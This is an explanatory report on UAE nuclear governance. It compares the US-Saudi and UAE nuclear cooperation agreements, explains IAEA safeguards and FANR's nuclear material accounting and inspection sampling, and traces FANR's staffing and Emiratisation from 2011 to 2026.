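The United States and Saudi Arabia completed their own 123 agreement in July 2026, after more than a decade of talks. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) announced it together with a separate bilateral safeguards agreement. Saudi Arabia plans two large reactors near its borders with Qatar and the UAE, and has asked four companies, including KEPCO, for bids.

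The Saudi agreement does not ban enrichment. It requires a two-year joint study of enrichment and the preceding conversion step. After the study, Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium covered by the agreement if both governments agree in writing. The limit would be 5 per cent, enough for most power reactors, but it could rise to 20 per cent after a second study. Enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

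The agreement also does not require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol. The IAEA would apply extra measures under the bilateral safeguards agreement, which its board must approve before any nuclear cooperation begins. Inspectors could visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already on site, but only at "covered sites", where Saudi Arabia carries out work under the American agreement. The Arms Control Association interprets this to mean that inspectors would gain no new right to visit undeclared sites elsewhere. Providing that right is one of the main purposes of the Additional Protocol.

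| | UAE agreement, 2009 | Saudi agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment in the country | Banned | Allowed for covered uranium if both governments agree after a joint study |
| Highest possible enrichment | None | 5 per cent, or 20 per cent after a second study |
| American enrichment technology | Excluded | Left for consultation after the study |
| Additional Protocol | Required before US exports | Not required |
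| Reach of the added inspection powers | The whole country | Covered sites |
| Length | 30 years | 30 years |
| Position in early December 2026 | In force | Under review in Congress |

After the US-Saudi nuclear agreement was signed, Trump posted "There will be no enrichment of material!" The National's *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* (2026) contrasts this post with reports of the actual terms. Trump also said the deal depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The published text contains neither condition. Two confidential letters also cover how the governments will carry out the agreement.

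Specialists disagree about how much protection the text provides. The Arms Control Association regards it as a dangerous precedent, partly because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would build a bomb if Iran did. Richard Nephew, a former US official who worked on Iran's nuclear programme, viewed it more favourably in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (2026). He noted that the study must assess the risk of proliferation and that the United States may not transfer secret data on how enrichment works. He also argued that the repeated need for American consent amounts to a veto over Saudi nuclear projects.

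That veto would matter less if Saudi Arabia could build a separate programme. The Wall Street Journal reported that the kingdom could pursue enrichment alone or with another supplier after ten years if the study did not support an American-built plant. The published text does not confirm this, and the term may be in one of the confidential letters. Article 7 of the UAE's agreement rules this out by prohibiting enrichment anywhere in the country, whoever supplies the technology.

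Several members of Congress have judged a Saudi agreement against the UAE's terms. Jim Risch and Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, both said in November 2025 that a Saudi agreement should meet the gold standard. As a senator, Marco Rubio wrote a bill that would have required Saudi Arabia to renounce enrichment and accept the Additional Protocol. The bill did not pass, and Rubio later recommended the Saudi agreement to Trump as secretary of state. A 2020 law normally requires the Additional Protocol, but a president can make an exception by sending Congress a report that explains why. The Trump administration sent one in November 2025.

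The administration submitted the agreement to Congress on 24 August 2026. It will take effect after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress passes a joint resolution of disapproval, which the president can veto. House Democrats introduced a resolution in September (Zengerle, 2026, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*), and Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced one in the Senate on 15 October.

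On 1 December the two senators expected a vote within about a week. Zengerle judged that the resolution was unlikely to win majorities in both chambers (*US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, 2026). The agreement was therefore not yet in force in early December, but AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, expected it to take effect later that month (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so the next Congress could still pass laws or use its budget powers to obstruct the agreement.

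### Whether the UAE will ask for new terms

The Saudi agreement looks like the kind of case the UAE obtained its equal-terms clause to cover. Unlike the UAE, Saudi Arabia would have a route to enrichment and no obligation to adopt the Additional Protocol. Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned that the deal could prompt other countries to ask for similar treatment, and noted that the UAE's agreement permits revision if a neighbour gets more permissive terms.

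As of early December 2026, the UAE does not appear to have publicly asked for a revision. UAE USA United's *UAE-US Partnership for Secure Nuclear Energy*, a page on a site that promotes relations between the two countries, still describes the 2009 agreement as "a powerful model" and cites the renunciation as one reason. Because the page is undated and promotional, it is weak evidence of what officials may be discussing in private.

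Timing may also explain the silence. The UAE could already argue that the United States has agreed better terms with Saudi Arabia, but its case will be clearer once those terms are in force. The United States could reply that it has promised the Saudis only a study and a later decision. The UAE might then ask for the same study, or wait to see whether the Saudis ever receive permission to enrich. In the meantime, it may not learn all the details of the Saudi terms, because the clause lets the United States withhold those protected by US law, possibly including the confidential letters.

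The UAE also has practical reasons to leave the agreement unchanged. It has fuel contracts for Barakah, it already operates under the Additional Protocol, and it has spent more than 15 years presenting its restraint as a reason to trust its programme. Even if a request succeeded, the UAE would have to repeal the ban in its own nuclear law before it could enrich uranium.

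## The Additional Protocol and the national accounts of nuclear material

The UAE neither enriches uranium nor reprocesses used fuel, but its reactors still produce plutonium because some of the uranium in their fuel turns into plutonium as they run. The used fuel in the storage pools at Barakah's four units will contain tonnes of it. The UAE therefore has to account for every fuel assembly (a bundle of fuel rods) and let the IAEA check its records, which FANR keeps. Two agreements with the IAEA determine what the UAE must report and where inspectors may go.

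### A safeguards agreement with most of its duties suspended

The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities (IAEA, 2022). In practice, nuclear material means uranium, plutonium and thorium. The UAE joined the treaty in 1995. It signed its safeguards agreement on 15 December 2002, according to its later nuclear treaty with the UK. The agreement entered into force on 9 October 2003.

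It follows the IAEA's standard text, which requires a government to:

- run a national system of accounting and control;
- send the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material, and then report every change;
- describe the design of each nuclear facility before material arrives there;
- admit inspectors to check the reports.

The UAE's small quantities protocol suspended most of these duties. More than 100 countries have had one, according to the IAEA. The UAE had the original version, which, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), suspends both the duty to submit an initial report and the IAEA's right to verify anything in the country. The IAEA tightened the standard wording in 2005 and no longer draws any conclusion about countries that still use the old version, of which there were 13 in mid-2025.

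A country loses the exemption when its holdings pass fixed limits or when it brings nuclear material into a facility such as a reactor. The protocol that exempted the UAE stopped operating on 16 February 2017, according to the IAEA's *Agreement Between the United Arab Emirates and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2021), and the two sides formally cancelled it on 6 September 2021. Fresh fuel for unit 1 probably triggered the 2017 change. That change came later than one would expect, because the United States had made ending the exemption a condition of its nuclear exports, and the builders had nearly finished unit 1 by then.

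In *The Evolution and Future of the UAE's Safeguards Systems*, Alhashimi, Brion and Al Shehhi (2023), all FANR employees, write that FANR used the delay to recruit, draft regulations, test software and hold workshops for companies that use nuclear material. This seems a sensible way for a newcomer to start, but the delay also meant that the UAE had no duty to give the IAEA a full inventory until more than seven years after FANR was founded.

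### Looking for what a government has not declared

The basic agreement deals mainly with material that a government has declared. The weakness of this became clear in 1991, when inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which had such an agreement in force. The IAEA cites Iraq, and later events in North Korea, as the reasons it needed more legal authority. Its board approved a model Additional Protocol in May 1997.

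The UAE signed its Additional Protocol on 8 April 2009, six weeks before it signed the agreement with the United States that required one. Gulf News' *UAE signs deal with IAEA on nuclear safeguards* names the signatories as Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, and Hamad Al Kaabi, who now runs FANR. The protocol entered into force on 20 December 2010.

Under the protocol, the UAE must tell the IAEA about things that involve no nuclear material at all. It has to describe:

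- research on the nuclear fuel cycle;
- every building on a nuclear site, and what people do there;
- uranium mines;
- factories that make certain sensitive equipment, such as parts for enrichment machines;
- exports of that equipment, and imports if the IAEA asks;
- its plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years.

Inspectors can use this information to choose places to visit. They normally give 24 hours' notice, but can give as little as two hours for a building on a site where they are already working. They can wipe surfaces with cloth and send the samples to a laboratory, which can find traces of enriched uranium or plutonium long after the material is gone.

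Under the protocol, inspectors can ask to see any building on a nuclear site. Elsewhere they generally need a reason, such as a declaration that conflicts with satellite images or trade records, and the government normally gets a chance to explain first. The government can also hide commercial secrets during a visit, provided the inspectors can still answer their question. An undeclared laboratory in an ordinary industrial district would therefore go uninspected until something drew the IAEA's attention to it.

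### From the operator's records to Vienna

Neither agreement binds companies directly, so FANR binds them through its licences and a regulation, FANR-REG-10, which covers both nuclear material accounting and the Additional Protocol. Alhashimi and colleagues counted about 80 small holders of nuclear material, besides Barakah, among FANR's roughly 4,000 licence holders. A typical small holder elsewhere might be a laboratory with a few grams of uranium, or a firm whose inspection cameras are shielded with depleted uranium.

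The national accounts start with the operator's records. An operator divides its premises into areas and records what nuclear material each area contains, its form and its exact location. ENEC set up a safeguards department in 2012, the year construction began, and commissioned its own accounting software.

The operator then reports each inventory change to FANR. Changes include deliveries, shipments, the uranium that a reactor consumes and the plutonium it makes. About once a year, the operator counts all its nuclear material and submits a list. Under the standard safeguards text, the government has 30 days from the end of the month to report a change to the IAEA, and 30 days from the count to send the list and the material balance. The government must report at once if an unusual event suggests that material has gone missing.

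FANR checks these reports before sending them on. At first its staff worked on paper and in Excel. They then built a trial database, learned from it what they needed, and bought a commercial system to replace it. Emirati employees wrote the specification, chose the supplier and tested the software. Small holders now file through a website that rejects faulty entries before they reach FANR. Alhashimi and colleagues say this has made the reports better and quicker, and that fewer need correcting. They give no figures, however, and are describing their own employer's system.

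FANR also inspects Barakah for safeguards about once a quarter, and early each year it checks the site description before sending the annual Additional Protocol update. It cannot visit every small holder of nuclear material as often, so it ranks them by the type and amount of material they hold, how often they move it, their compliance record and their staff turnover. FANR found that companies with high turnover tend to get worse at following the rules, presumably because the person who understood the records has left. In 2025 FANR carried out 48 inspections related to safeguards and another 98 of import and export controls, according to Aletihad's *UAE met nuclear non-proliferation obligations, 78% of inspectors UAE nationals* (2026).

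Until about 2020, FANR licensed safeguards separately. It then combined safeguards, safety and security in a single licence, and a mixed team now inspects small holders for all three. Alhashimi and colleagues advise other new regulators to combine the three from the start, because merging them later is hard, especially merging the computer systems.

The IAEA makes the last check. Its inspectors compare the UAE's reports with the operator's records and with the material itself, and they must reach their own findings rather than simply adopt FANR's.

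### One fuel assembly, from import to storage pool

KEPCO Nuclear Fuel makes a fuel assembly in South Korea by sealing uranium pellets into 236 metal rods and fixing the rods in a frame more than four metres long. The assembly contains roughly 430 kilograms of uranium and has a permanent serial number.

FANR has to authorise the import. Other governments may also have a say, because the uranium could have been mined in one country and enriched in another before it reached South Korea. The UAE had ten nuclear cooperation agreements by 2023, and such agreements attach conditions that can still apply once the material is in the reactor. FANR therefore has to know which government's conditions apply to which material. According to Alhashimi and colleagues, the requests, consents and confirmations pass through so many parties that there are many opportunities to lose track and delay a shipment.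 FANR was researching whether a distributed ledger, a shared record that no single party can secretly alter, would help.

When a fuel assembly leaves, South Korea reports the export to the IAEA, and the UAE reports the arrival. If the two reports do not match, the IAEA knows to ask where the assembly went. The UAE could not hide an imported assembly just by leaving it out of its own accounts, because the exporter would also have to leave it unreported.

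At Barakah, staff of the operator, Nawah, read the fuel assembly's serial number, record it and put the assembly in the fresh fuel store. IAEA inspectors can count the assemblies there and use a radiation detector to confirm that they contain enriched uranium. At the next refuelling, a crane lowers the assembly into the reactor. Inspectors check the core while the reactor vessel is open. After Nawah closes the vessel, seals or cameras would reveal any attempt to reopen it.

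The assembly typically spends three cycles in the reactor, about four and a half years, and plutonium builds up inside it. Nawah calculates the amount from the power the assembly has produced, rather than by weighing it, and reports it as an increase in the inventory, with a matching decrease in uranium.

The crane then moves the assembly under water to the storage pool. The assembly is now so radioactive that a person standing next to it without shielding would receive a fatal dose within minutes. A thief would need a heavy shielded container and a crane, and cameras watch the places where either could be used. Inspectors can also view the pool from above through a device that picks up the faint blue glow of used fuel. The assembly's records stay open as long as it is in the pool.

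*Safeguards Licencing at Nuclear Facilities in the UAE*, from APSN, a network of safeguards bodies in the Asia-Pacific region, notes that the designers allowed for the cameras and seals during design and construction so that the IAEA could later work with little disruption to the plant. Running cables and mounting cameras inside a finished reactor building would have been much harder.

### Why a power reactor mostly counts whole items

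Nuclear accountants use one equation everywhere:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Material unaccounted for (MUF) equals (PB + X − Y) − PE. PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the amount that should be there according to the records, and PE is the amount people actually find.

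Suppose a reactor unit starts the year with 400 assemblies, receives 80 and ships none. The records should show 480. If Nawah's staff count 480, MUF is zero. If they count 479, either the records are wrong or an assembly is missing, and FANR will want to know which. Nawah cannot attribute the difference to imprecise measurement, because its staff count whole assemblies.

Nuclear material is much harder to account for in plants that handle it as powder or liquid. If a reprocessing plant separated 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 per cent, its accounts could be out by 80 kilograms without any wrongdoing. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount with which a country might be able to make a bomb, so that error would be ten times as large as the theft inspectors are looking for. By giving up enrichment and reprocessing,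 the UAE also spared FANR the most difficult accounting in the industry.

Counting assemblies does not confirm that each one contains what its serial number implies. Someone could replace an assembly with a dummy, or swap some of its rods for steel ones. Inspectors therefore also measure some assemblies with instruments, and they have to decide how many.

### How many assemblies to check

The IAEA's sampling formula is:

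n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of items in the store, d is the number that someone has tampered with, β is the chance the inspectors will accept of missing all the tampered items, and n is the number of items they must check.

If inspectors choose n items at random out of N, the probability that they miss any particular dummy is 1 − n/N. The probability that they miss all d dummies is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

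An APR-1400 core contains 241 assemblies, so let N be 241 used assemblies in a pool. Each holds about 4 to 5 kilograms of plutonium, so a diverter would need two of them for one significant quantity, and d is 2. If the inspectors accept a 10 per cent chance of missing the diversion, β is 0.1. The square root of 0.1 is about 0.316, so n ≈ 241 × 0.684 ≈ 164.8, and the inspectors must check 165 assemblies.

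The formula is an approximation, but an exact calculation gives the same answer here. With 165 assemblies checked, 76 remain unchecked, and the chance that both dummies are among them is 76/241 × 75/240, or 9.9 per cent. With 164 checked, it would be 10.1 per cent, so 165 is the smallest sample that brings the chance below 10 per cent.

The number falls quickly if the diverter has to tamper with more assemblies:

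| Assemblies tampered with | Assemblies to check out of 241 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 217 |
| 2 | 165 |
| 4 | 106 |
| 8 | 61 |

A diverter who takes a few rods from each of many assemblies therefore gives inspectors more chances to pick an affected one. But each affected assembly looks almost normal, so inspectors need a more sensitive instrument to notice the change. The formula assumes that a check always recognises a dummy, which is reasonable for an assembly made entirely of steel but not for one with ten rods missing.

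Checking 165 out of 241 is a lot of work. Inspectors would need to check only 71 if they accepted an even chance of missing the diversion. Cameras and seals also reduce the work, because if they show that nobody has moved the fuel since the last visit, inspectors have less reason to measure it all again. The arithmetic would work equally well for AI chips if an inspector could reliably tell a real chip from a substitute.

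### The initial inventory and the 2014 advisory mission

Once the exemption ended in February 2017, the UAE had to report all the nuclear material in the country to the IAEA. FANR compiled the initial inventory from its national register and sent it through the UAE's mission in Vienna. Inspectors then visited Barakah and some of the sites holding small amounts of material. By late May they had confirmed that the inventory was correct and complete, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA verifies UAE nuclear material inventory* (2017).

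Correctness is easier to establish than completeness, since an inspector can go to a listed place and see whether the material is there. To establish that nothing is missing from the list, the IAEA has to rely on other evidence, such as suppliers' export reports and its wider access under the Additional Protocol. The UAE was also an easy case in 2017. No reactor had run, so there was no used fuel, and the main entry would have been a set of new fuel assemblies with serial numbers. The check was good evidence that FANR could compile a proper register, but it did not yet test how FANR would cope with four working reactors.

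FANR had already sought outside advice on the register through a 2014 IAEA advisory mission on its system of accounting and control. UAE Mission to the IAEA's *UAE Hosts IAEA Occupational Radiation Protection Appraisal Service mission* lists it among the reviews the country had hosted since 2011, but does not include the experts' findings. Alhashimi and colleagues mention it only as one form of IAEA support during the years of exemption. The mission came early enough for FANR to change its procedures before any fuel arrived. Without the findings, it is evidence that the UAE was willing to seek advice, but little evidence of how good the system was.

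### What the IAEA now concludes about the UAE

Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about every country under safeguards. For a country with only a basic agreement, the IAEA can conclude at most that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. If the country also has an Additional Protocol, and the IAEA has found no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities, the IAEA can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

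The UAE first received the IAEA's broader conclusion for 2022 (Al Suwaidi, Frears and colleagues, *UAE Safeguards Experience to Facilitate IAEA Activities*, 2024). The latest, for 2025, is the fourth in a row (Rasheed, *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, 2026). The Emirati press has not always been clear about what the conclusion means. A November report in Arabic (Al Bayan, *الإمارات تؤكد التزامها بحظر الانتشار النووي*, 2026) describes it as confirming the peaceful use of declared material. That is a lesser finding, because the broader conclusion also covers undeclared material.

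The UAE took twelve years to get this recognition after the Additional Protocol entered into force. The small quantities protocol still applied for the first six years. According to Al Hammadi in *UAE receives IAEA’s highest recognition for nuclear safeguards*, the UAE and the IAEA then had to agree on detailed technical arrangements for inspections, and they finished the last part in 2021. The IAEA also needs time to compare a country's declarations with all the other information it can find.

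The UAE was one of 75 countries, out of the 137 with both agreements in force, for which the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 2024. For another 61, the agency could vouch only for declared material. The UAE's position is respectable, but the group is larger than Al Hammadi's phrase "a small group of countries" suggests.

The conclusion lets the IAEA inspect less often, under what it calls integrated safeguards. To decide how often, its analysts work out the routes by which a country could obtain weapons material and estimate how long each would take. The IAEA sorts these routes into those that would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer, and puts more effort into the short ones and those that involve the most sensitive material. The UAE has used fuel but no known plant that could extract the plutonium in it. Any route through Barakah would require both removing fuel assemblies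 and reprocessing them in a secret plant, and the IAEA could detect either step.

Between July 2024 and June 2025 the IAEA also approved routine use of remote data transmission at the UAE's reactors. Inspectors can receive data from the agency's equipment without travelling to Barakah.

The IAEA's broader conclusion covers a single year. It means that the agency looked for undeclared nuclear material or activities and found no sign of any, which is weaker than proof that none exist. The conclusion does not cover whether the plant is safe or whether Dubai's port stops sensitive goods on their way to other countries.

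### Registering the radiation sources already in use

FANR also had to build a register of radiation sources, which was in one respect harder than accounting for nuclear material. Barakah's fuel arrived after FANR existed, in a few large shipments that the exporting country also reported, but hospitals, laboratories and oil companies had already been using radiation sources for decades. Most of these sources contain no nuclear material as the IAEA defines it, so the safeguards agreement does not cover them and IAEA inspectors do not check the register.

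FANR relied on existing users to apply for licences, and some groups were slow to respond. By late 2011 it had reportedly received 580 applications and issued 413 licences. It could contact the applicants behind the 167 applications still without a licence, but it had no list of users who had never applied. The longer a group went without responding, the harder it was to tell whether its members had no sources or were ignoring the law.

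Specialists call a radioactive source "orphan" when someone has lost, abandoned or stolen it and no regulator controls it. A licensing system cannot find orphan sources on its own because they have no owner to register them, so somebody has to look for them, for example with radiation detectors at borders and scrapyards. In 1987 scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia broke open a source from an abandoned radiotherapy clinic, and four people died. The IAEA team that reviewed FANR in December 2011 told the UAE government to expand its arrangements for dealing with orphan sources.

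New sources are easier to account for because an importer needs FANR's permission before bringing one into the country. Aletihad reported that in 2025 FANR issued more than 1,600 import and export permits for radiation sources and about 1,770 licences to medical and other users, and carried out 227 inspections of places that use the sources. Sources that entered the country before 2009 did not go through the import check. FANR knows about them only if their owners applied for a licence, an earlier regulator had them on file, or someone has since found them.

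## Hiring foreign experts while training Emiratis

FANR had 17 employees in 2009, according to a talk by its second director general, Christer Viktorsson, in the IAEA's *Governing New Nuclear Power Programmes* (2021). By September 2011 it had 128 and was reviewing ENEC's application to build the first two reactors. It could not have waited for Emiratis to qualify, because a student who began a four-year engineering degree in autumn 2009 would have graduated in 2013, a year after construction started. FANR therefore hired experienced foreigners to do the first reviews and inspections, and recruited young Emiratis to learn from them.

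### Where the first staff came from

Hiring began before the law that created FANR. William Travers, the first director general, started work on a regulator for the UAE in 2008, according to MEED's *William Travers* (2013). He had joined the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a radiological physicist and was its executive director for operations, the most senior post on its staff, from 1998 to 2004. He also represented the commission on the IAEA body that oversees safety standards, and later worked at the IAEA as special assistant to the deputy director general for nuclear safety and security. He therefore knew how to run a large regulator and was familiar with the IAEA standards that the UAE had promised to follow.

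Viktorsson, a Swedish-Finnish nuclear physicist, also moved to Abu Dhabi in 2008. He described his career in The National's *More Emiratis needed for UAE nuclear industry, says new chief*. In Finland he produced isotopes for cancer treatment, and in Sweden he inspected welds and pipes in nuclear plants. He then joined the Swedish regulator, led a project there after the Chernobyl accident, and worked on safety standards at the IAEA. At FANR he became deputy director general for operations.

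FANR found it easier to staff its work on radiation sources. Experienced specialists transferred from the old radiation department, and FANR hired others who were already working in radiation protection in the UAE. It had to look abroad for reactor specialists, and it signed agreements with international recruitment agencies.

The agencies did not find people as fast as FANR had hoped. In 2011 FANR planned to have more than 220 staff by the end of 2012, but it had 186 in mid-2015 and 202 in April 2016. It also planned to expand the nuclear safety department from 27 people in 2011 to 48 by the end of 2013, and the radiation safety department from 29 to 57. The IAEA team that visited in December 2011 noticed many vacancies but judged the numbers adequate for the work at that stage, counting the outside specialists FANR had on contract. FANR apparently licensed the construction of all four reactors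 with fewer staff than it had planned.

In late 2011, FANR's specialists came from 22 countries. Competent American and French regulators may still disagree about how serious a fault is or how much evidence to ask for. FANR wrote its own procedures early on so that staff would do things, in Viktorsson's words, "the FANR way". A committee of senior managers met about three times a month to work on them. In 2011 FANR had not finished all the procedures, and the full-time coordinator seemed to have no support staff. The procedures also helped with training, because an Emirati could look up how to do a task after the foreigner who used to do it had left.

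### Scholarships with five years' service

In 2009 FANR, ENEC and Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi launched a scholarship programme for UAE nationals. Students took undergraduate and graduate degrees in mechanical, electrical and nuclear engineering, some of them in the United States, France and Britain. The partner organisations interviewed and selected the candidates. By late 2011 the programme had 166 students.

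In return, each student had to work for five years after graduating at either FANR, the regulator, or ENEC, the plant's owner. Students could choose between them, as long as there was a vacancy, and the two offered comparable terms. The IAEA team singled this out as good practice. Comparable terms matter because power companies can often pay engineers more than a government agency can, and a regulator that loses the best graduates will struggle to challenge the company that hired them.

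This equality was guaranteed only at the start of a career. After five years, ENEC or an oil company could make a better offer. The scheme also meant that some future regulators and operators would study together and know each other well. That could help them exchange information, but make it harder for an inspector to be strict with a former classmate.

The scholarships could supply only a small part of the workforce. The UAE estimated that its nuclear programme would need 2,300 qualified people by 2020, so 166 students were about 7 per cent of that number. ENEC expected Koreans to fill between half and three-quarters of the operator posts at Barakah for at least ten years.

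Khalifa University opened a nuclear engineering department in September 2010. By September 2020 it had produced 73 graduates: 31 with bachelor's degrees, 39 with master's degrees and three with doctorates. FANR, ENEC and Nawah were the department's main stakeholders. FANR's Emirati staff alone grew by about 100 between 2011 and 2021, so it would have had to recruit elsewhere even if it had hired all 73.

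Undergraduates at Khalifa could take nuclear engineering only as a minor, alongside a degree in another branch of engineering. The minor's five courses covered radiation, heat and fluid flow, reactor physics, plant operation, and non-proliferation and security. A graduate would understand how a reactor works but would still have to learn how to regulate one.

### Mentors and early careers

In 2011 most of FANR's Emirati employees were in entry-level jobs. They had a science degree, the minimum requirement, but no relevant experience. FANR gave each of them a mentor and a work plan that set out their tasks, their courses and the length of each phase.

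Mentoring did not solve the problem quickly. When Viktorsson became director general in June 2015, he told The National that FANR's training and mentoring had to be "more systematic and stronger" so that Emiratis could see a career ahead of them. FANR also struggled to attract interns. It had programmes with Khalifa University and the University of Sharjah and was willing to offer interns jobs, but few accepted. Viktorsson said this was because nuclear engineering was a new discipline in the country.

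FANR was slow to define what its staff needed to know. In 2011 it had a project to list the competencies for different jobs. Five years later it was still developing a competency framework for new Emirati employees, according to Gulf News' *Emiratis make up majority of nuclear regulator’s workforce*.

FANR's main scheme for new engineers is the Developee Engineers Programme, which took in its third group in 2018, as Emirates 24|7 reported. About 30 people had graduated from it by April 2021. In 2019 FANR added a programme for future managers. By September 2021 that programme had assessed 40 directors, managers and potential successors, according to Viktorsson (2021), in *Emirati Nuclear Experts leading UAE's future nuclear energy*.

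### How a trainee becomes an inspector

FANR's inspectors need legal training as well as technical knowledge, because what they find may lead to a prosecution. The qualification programme that FANR described to the IAEA team in 2011 had three stages:

1. The trainee takes a two-week course in the skills and knowledge an inspector needs.
2. The Ministry of Justice gives three days of training in the work of a judicial officer.
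3. A committee reviews the trainee's qualifications and practical experience, conducts an interview and explains the code of conduct. FANR then issues an inspector's identity card.

The courses took less than three weeks in total, so trainees must have learned most of the job in the field. When FANR inspected a hospital or an industrial firm, an experienced inspector took one or two trainees along. Experts from the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety, the technical body behind South Korea's regulator, helped FANR's inspectors on visits to factories making parts for Barakah.

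The IAEA team advised FANR to pay special attention to inspectors who would oversee the testing and operation of reactors, because these inspectors take a long time to train. It suggested sending staff to Shin Kori, the Korean plant that Barakah was modelled on, while new reactors were starting up there. Inspectors could then watch a startup before having to judge one at Barakah.

By April 2016 FANR had five inspectors based at Barakah, with others visiting from head office. By February 2026 it had qualified more than 90 inspectors since the programme began, though some may have since left. At that point, 78 per cent of its nuclear inspectors were Emirati.

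### Staff numbers from 2011 to 2026

FANR's managers have given staff numbers to reviewers, conferences and journalists. The figure of 202 comes from a presentation at an IAEA conference in Vienna on 11–15 April 2016, which Thomson reported on. The 2022 figures come from that year's annual report, as reported in TRENDS MENA's *Emiratis make up 74% of Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation workforce*.

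Rasheed, in *76% of UAE's nuclear regulation workforce comprises Emiratis*, gives a staff total of 254 from a briefing held on a Tuesday. The briefing was almost certainly on 4 February 2025, the date of Aletihad's *Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation to launch transformational projects in 2025* (2025). The newest figures are from a briefing on 11 February 2026, which Aletihad also covered. FANR published its 2025 annual report in August 2026, but Al Bayan's summary covers inspections, emergency drills and research, and gives no staff numbers.

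| Date | Total staff | Emirati share | Emiratis | Foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | 128 | 53% | 68 | 60 |
| Mid-2015 | 186 | 57% | 106 | 80 |
| April 2016 | 202 | 62% | 125 | 77 |
| 2018 | 241 | 66% | 159 | 82 |
| April 2021 | 245 | 68% | 167 | 78 |
| September 2021 | 245 | 72% | 176 | 69 |
| 2022 | 248 | 74% | 184 | 64 |
| February 2025 | 254 | 76% | 193 | 61 |
| February 2026 | 245 | 79% | 194 | 51 |

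FANR gave exact numbers of Emiratis and foreigners only in April 2016. The other entries in the last two columns are calculated from the percentages and could be off by one or two. For September 2021, Viktorsson gave the total as "over 245". The rise in the Emirati share between April and September 2021 looks too large for five months, so the April percentage may already have been out of date.

The Emirati share of FANR's staff rose throughout. Between 2011 and 2018, FANR added about 90 Emiratis and about 20 foreigners, training nationals alongside the foreigners. The number of foreigners was highest in 2018, while FANR was still deciding whether unit 1 could operate. After 2018, total staff hardly changed, but by February 2026 FANR had about 35 more Emiratis and 31 fewer foreigners, so nationals were now replacing foreign staff, at least in number.

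In the year to February 2026, the number of Emiratis barely changed while the number of foreigners fell by about ten, so almost all of the rise in the Emirati share from 76 to 79 per cent came from foreigners leaving. FANR may have planned this, since the last reactor had entered commercial operation in September 2024 and it had less licensing work to do. But the share would also have risen if FANR had lost experts it wanted to keep.

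### Seniority, retention and pay

Emiratis made up 62 per cent of the regulator's staff in 2016. Administration had 35 Emiratis and seven foreigners, while the operations division had 83 Emiratis and 63 foreigners, an Emirati share of 57 per cent. The overall share doesn't measure how much of the regulating Emiratis did, because it includes administrative staff and counts a trainee the same as a head of department. Emiratis already ran some departments by 2015, including security and inspections.

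Emiratis probably held 43 per cent of the regulator's leadership posts in September 2021. The best evidence is Viktorsson's statement that month that "43% of Emiratis are holding leadership position." Taken literally, this would mean about 76 Emirati leaders in an organisation of 245, which seems too many. If he meant the share of posts, foreigners made up 28 per cent of the staff but held 57 per cent of the leadership posts, ten years after the IAEA team had found most Emiratis in entry-level jobs.

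Later figures do not show how much this has changed. Viktorsson counted 79 Emiratis in nuclear safety, security, non-proliferation and radiation safety in 2021. In February 2026 FANR said that 73 per cent of its Emirati employees, or about 140 people, had technical roles. Those roles could include software engineers and laboratory staff, so the number of nuclear specialists may have grown by less than the two figures suggest.

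FANR may depend on a fairly small number of people for its knowledge of the reactors. Its 36 inspections at Barakah in 2025 took almost 1,300 person-days, about a year's work for six full-time staff. Many more than six people would have taken part, and others review documents in the office. Even so, losing two or three experienced reactor inspectors could matter more than a change of several percentage points in the overall Emirati share of staff.

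There is little evidence on retention. Viktorsson acknowledged in 2015 that some Emiratis had left, and thought the lack of a clear career path might be one reason. As a rough estimate from published figures, at least a dozen Emiratis, or about one in 15 of FANR's Emirati staff, left between September 2021 and the end of 2022. FANR recruited 22 Emiratis in 2022, but its Emirati staff grew by only seven or eight over those 15 months, assuming that the 2022 figure is for the end of the year.

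That is not an alarming rate, but the effect depends on who left. A trainee who leaves after a year is easier to replace than an engineer who has spent ten years learning the APR-1400. FANR treats high turnover as a warning sign at the small companies it inspects, and the same test would be useful for FANR itself. It would also help to know how many of the 166 scholarship students stayed after their five years of service. All of them should have finished by now if they graduated on time and started work immediately.

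The staff figures also leave out pay. FANR has to offer foreigners enough to move to Abu Dhabi, and Emiratis enough to turn down the operator and the oil industry. The IAEA team found in 2011 that the government was funding FANR adequately, but a country with a smaller budget might not be able to pay for as many senior foreigners and trainees. Any difference in pay between foreigners and Emiratis doing similar work could also affect who stays.

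### How far to rely on foreigners

In 2011, the IAEA team thought FANR's experienced foreigners were a good solution for the time being, but called their high proportion "a vulnerability". It also warned FANR not to become too dependent on key individuals. The team wanted Emiratis to hold more of the senior technical posts, but not so quickly that it put safety at risk. It suggested a long-term target for a reasonable percentage of Emiratis at every level, and described full Emiratisation as "not a realistic or even desirable target".

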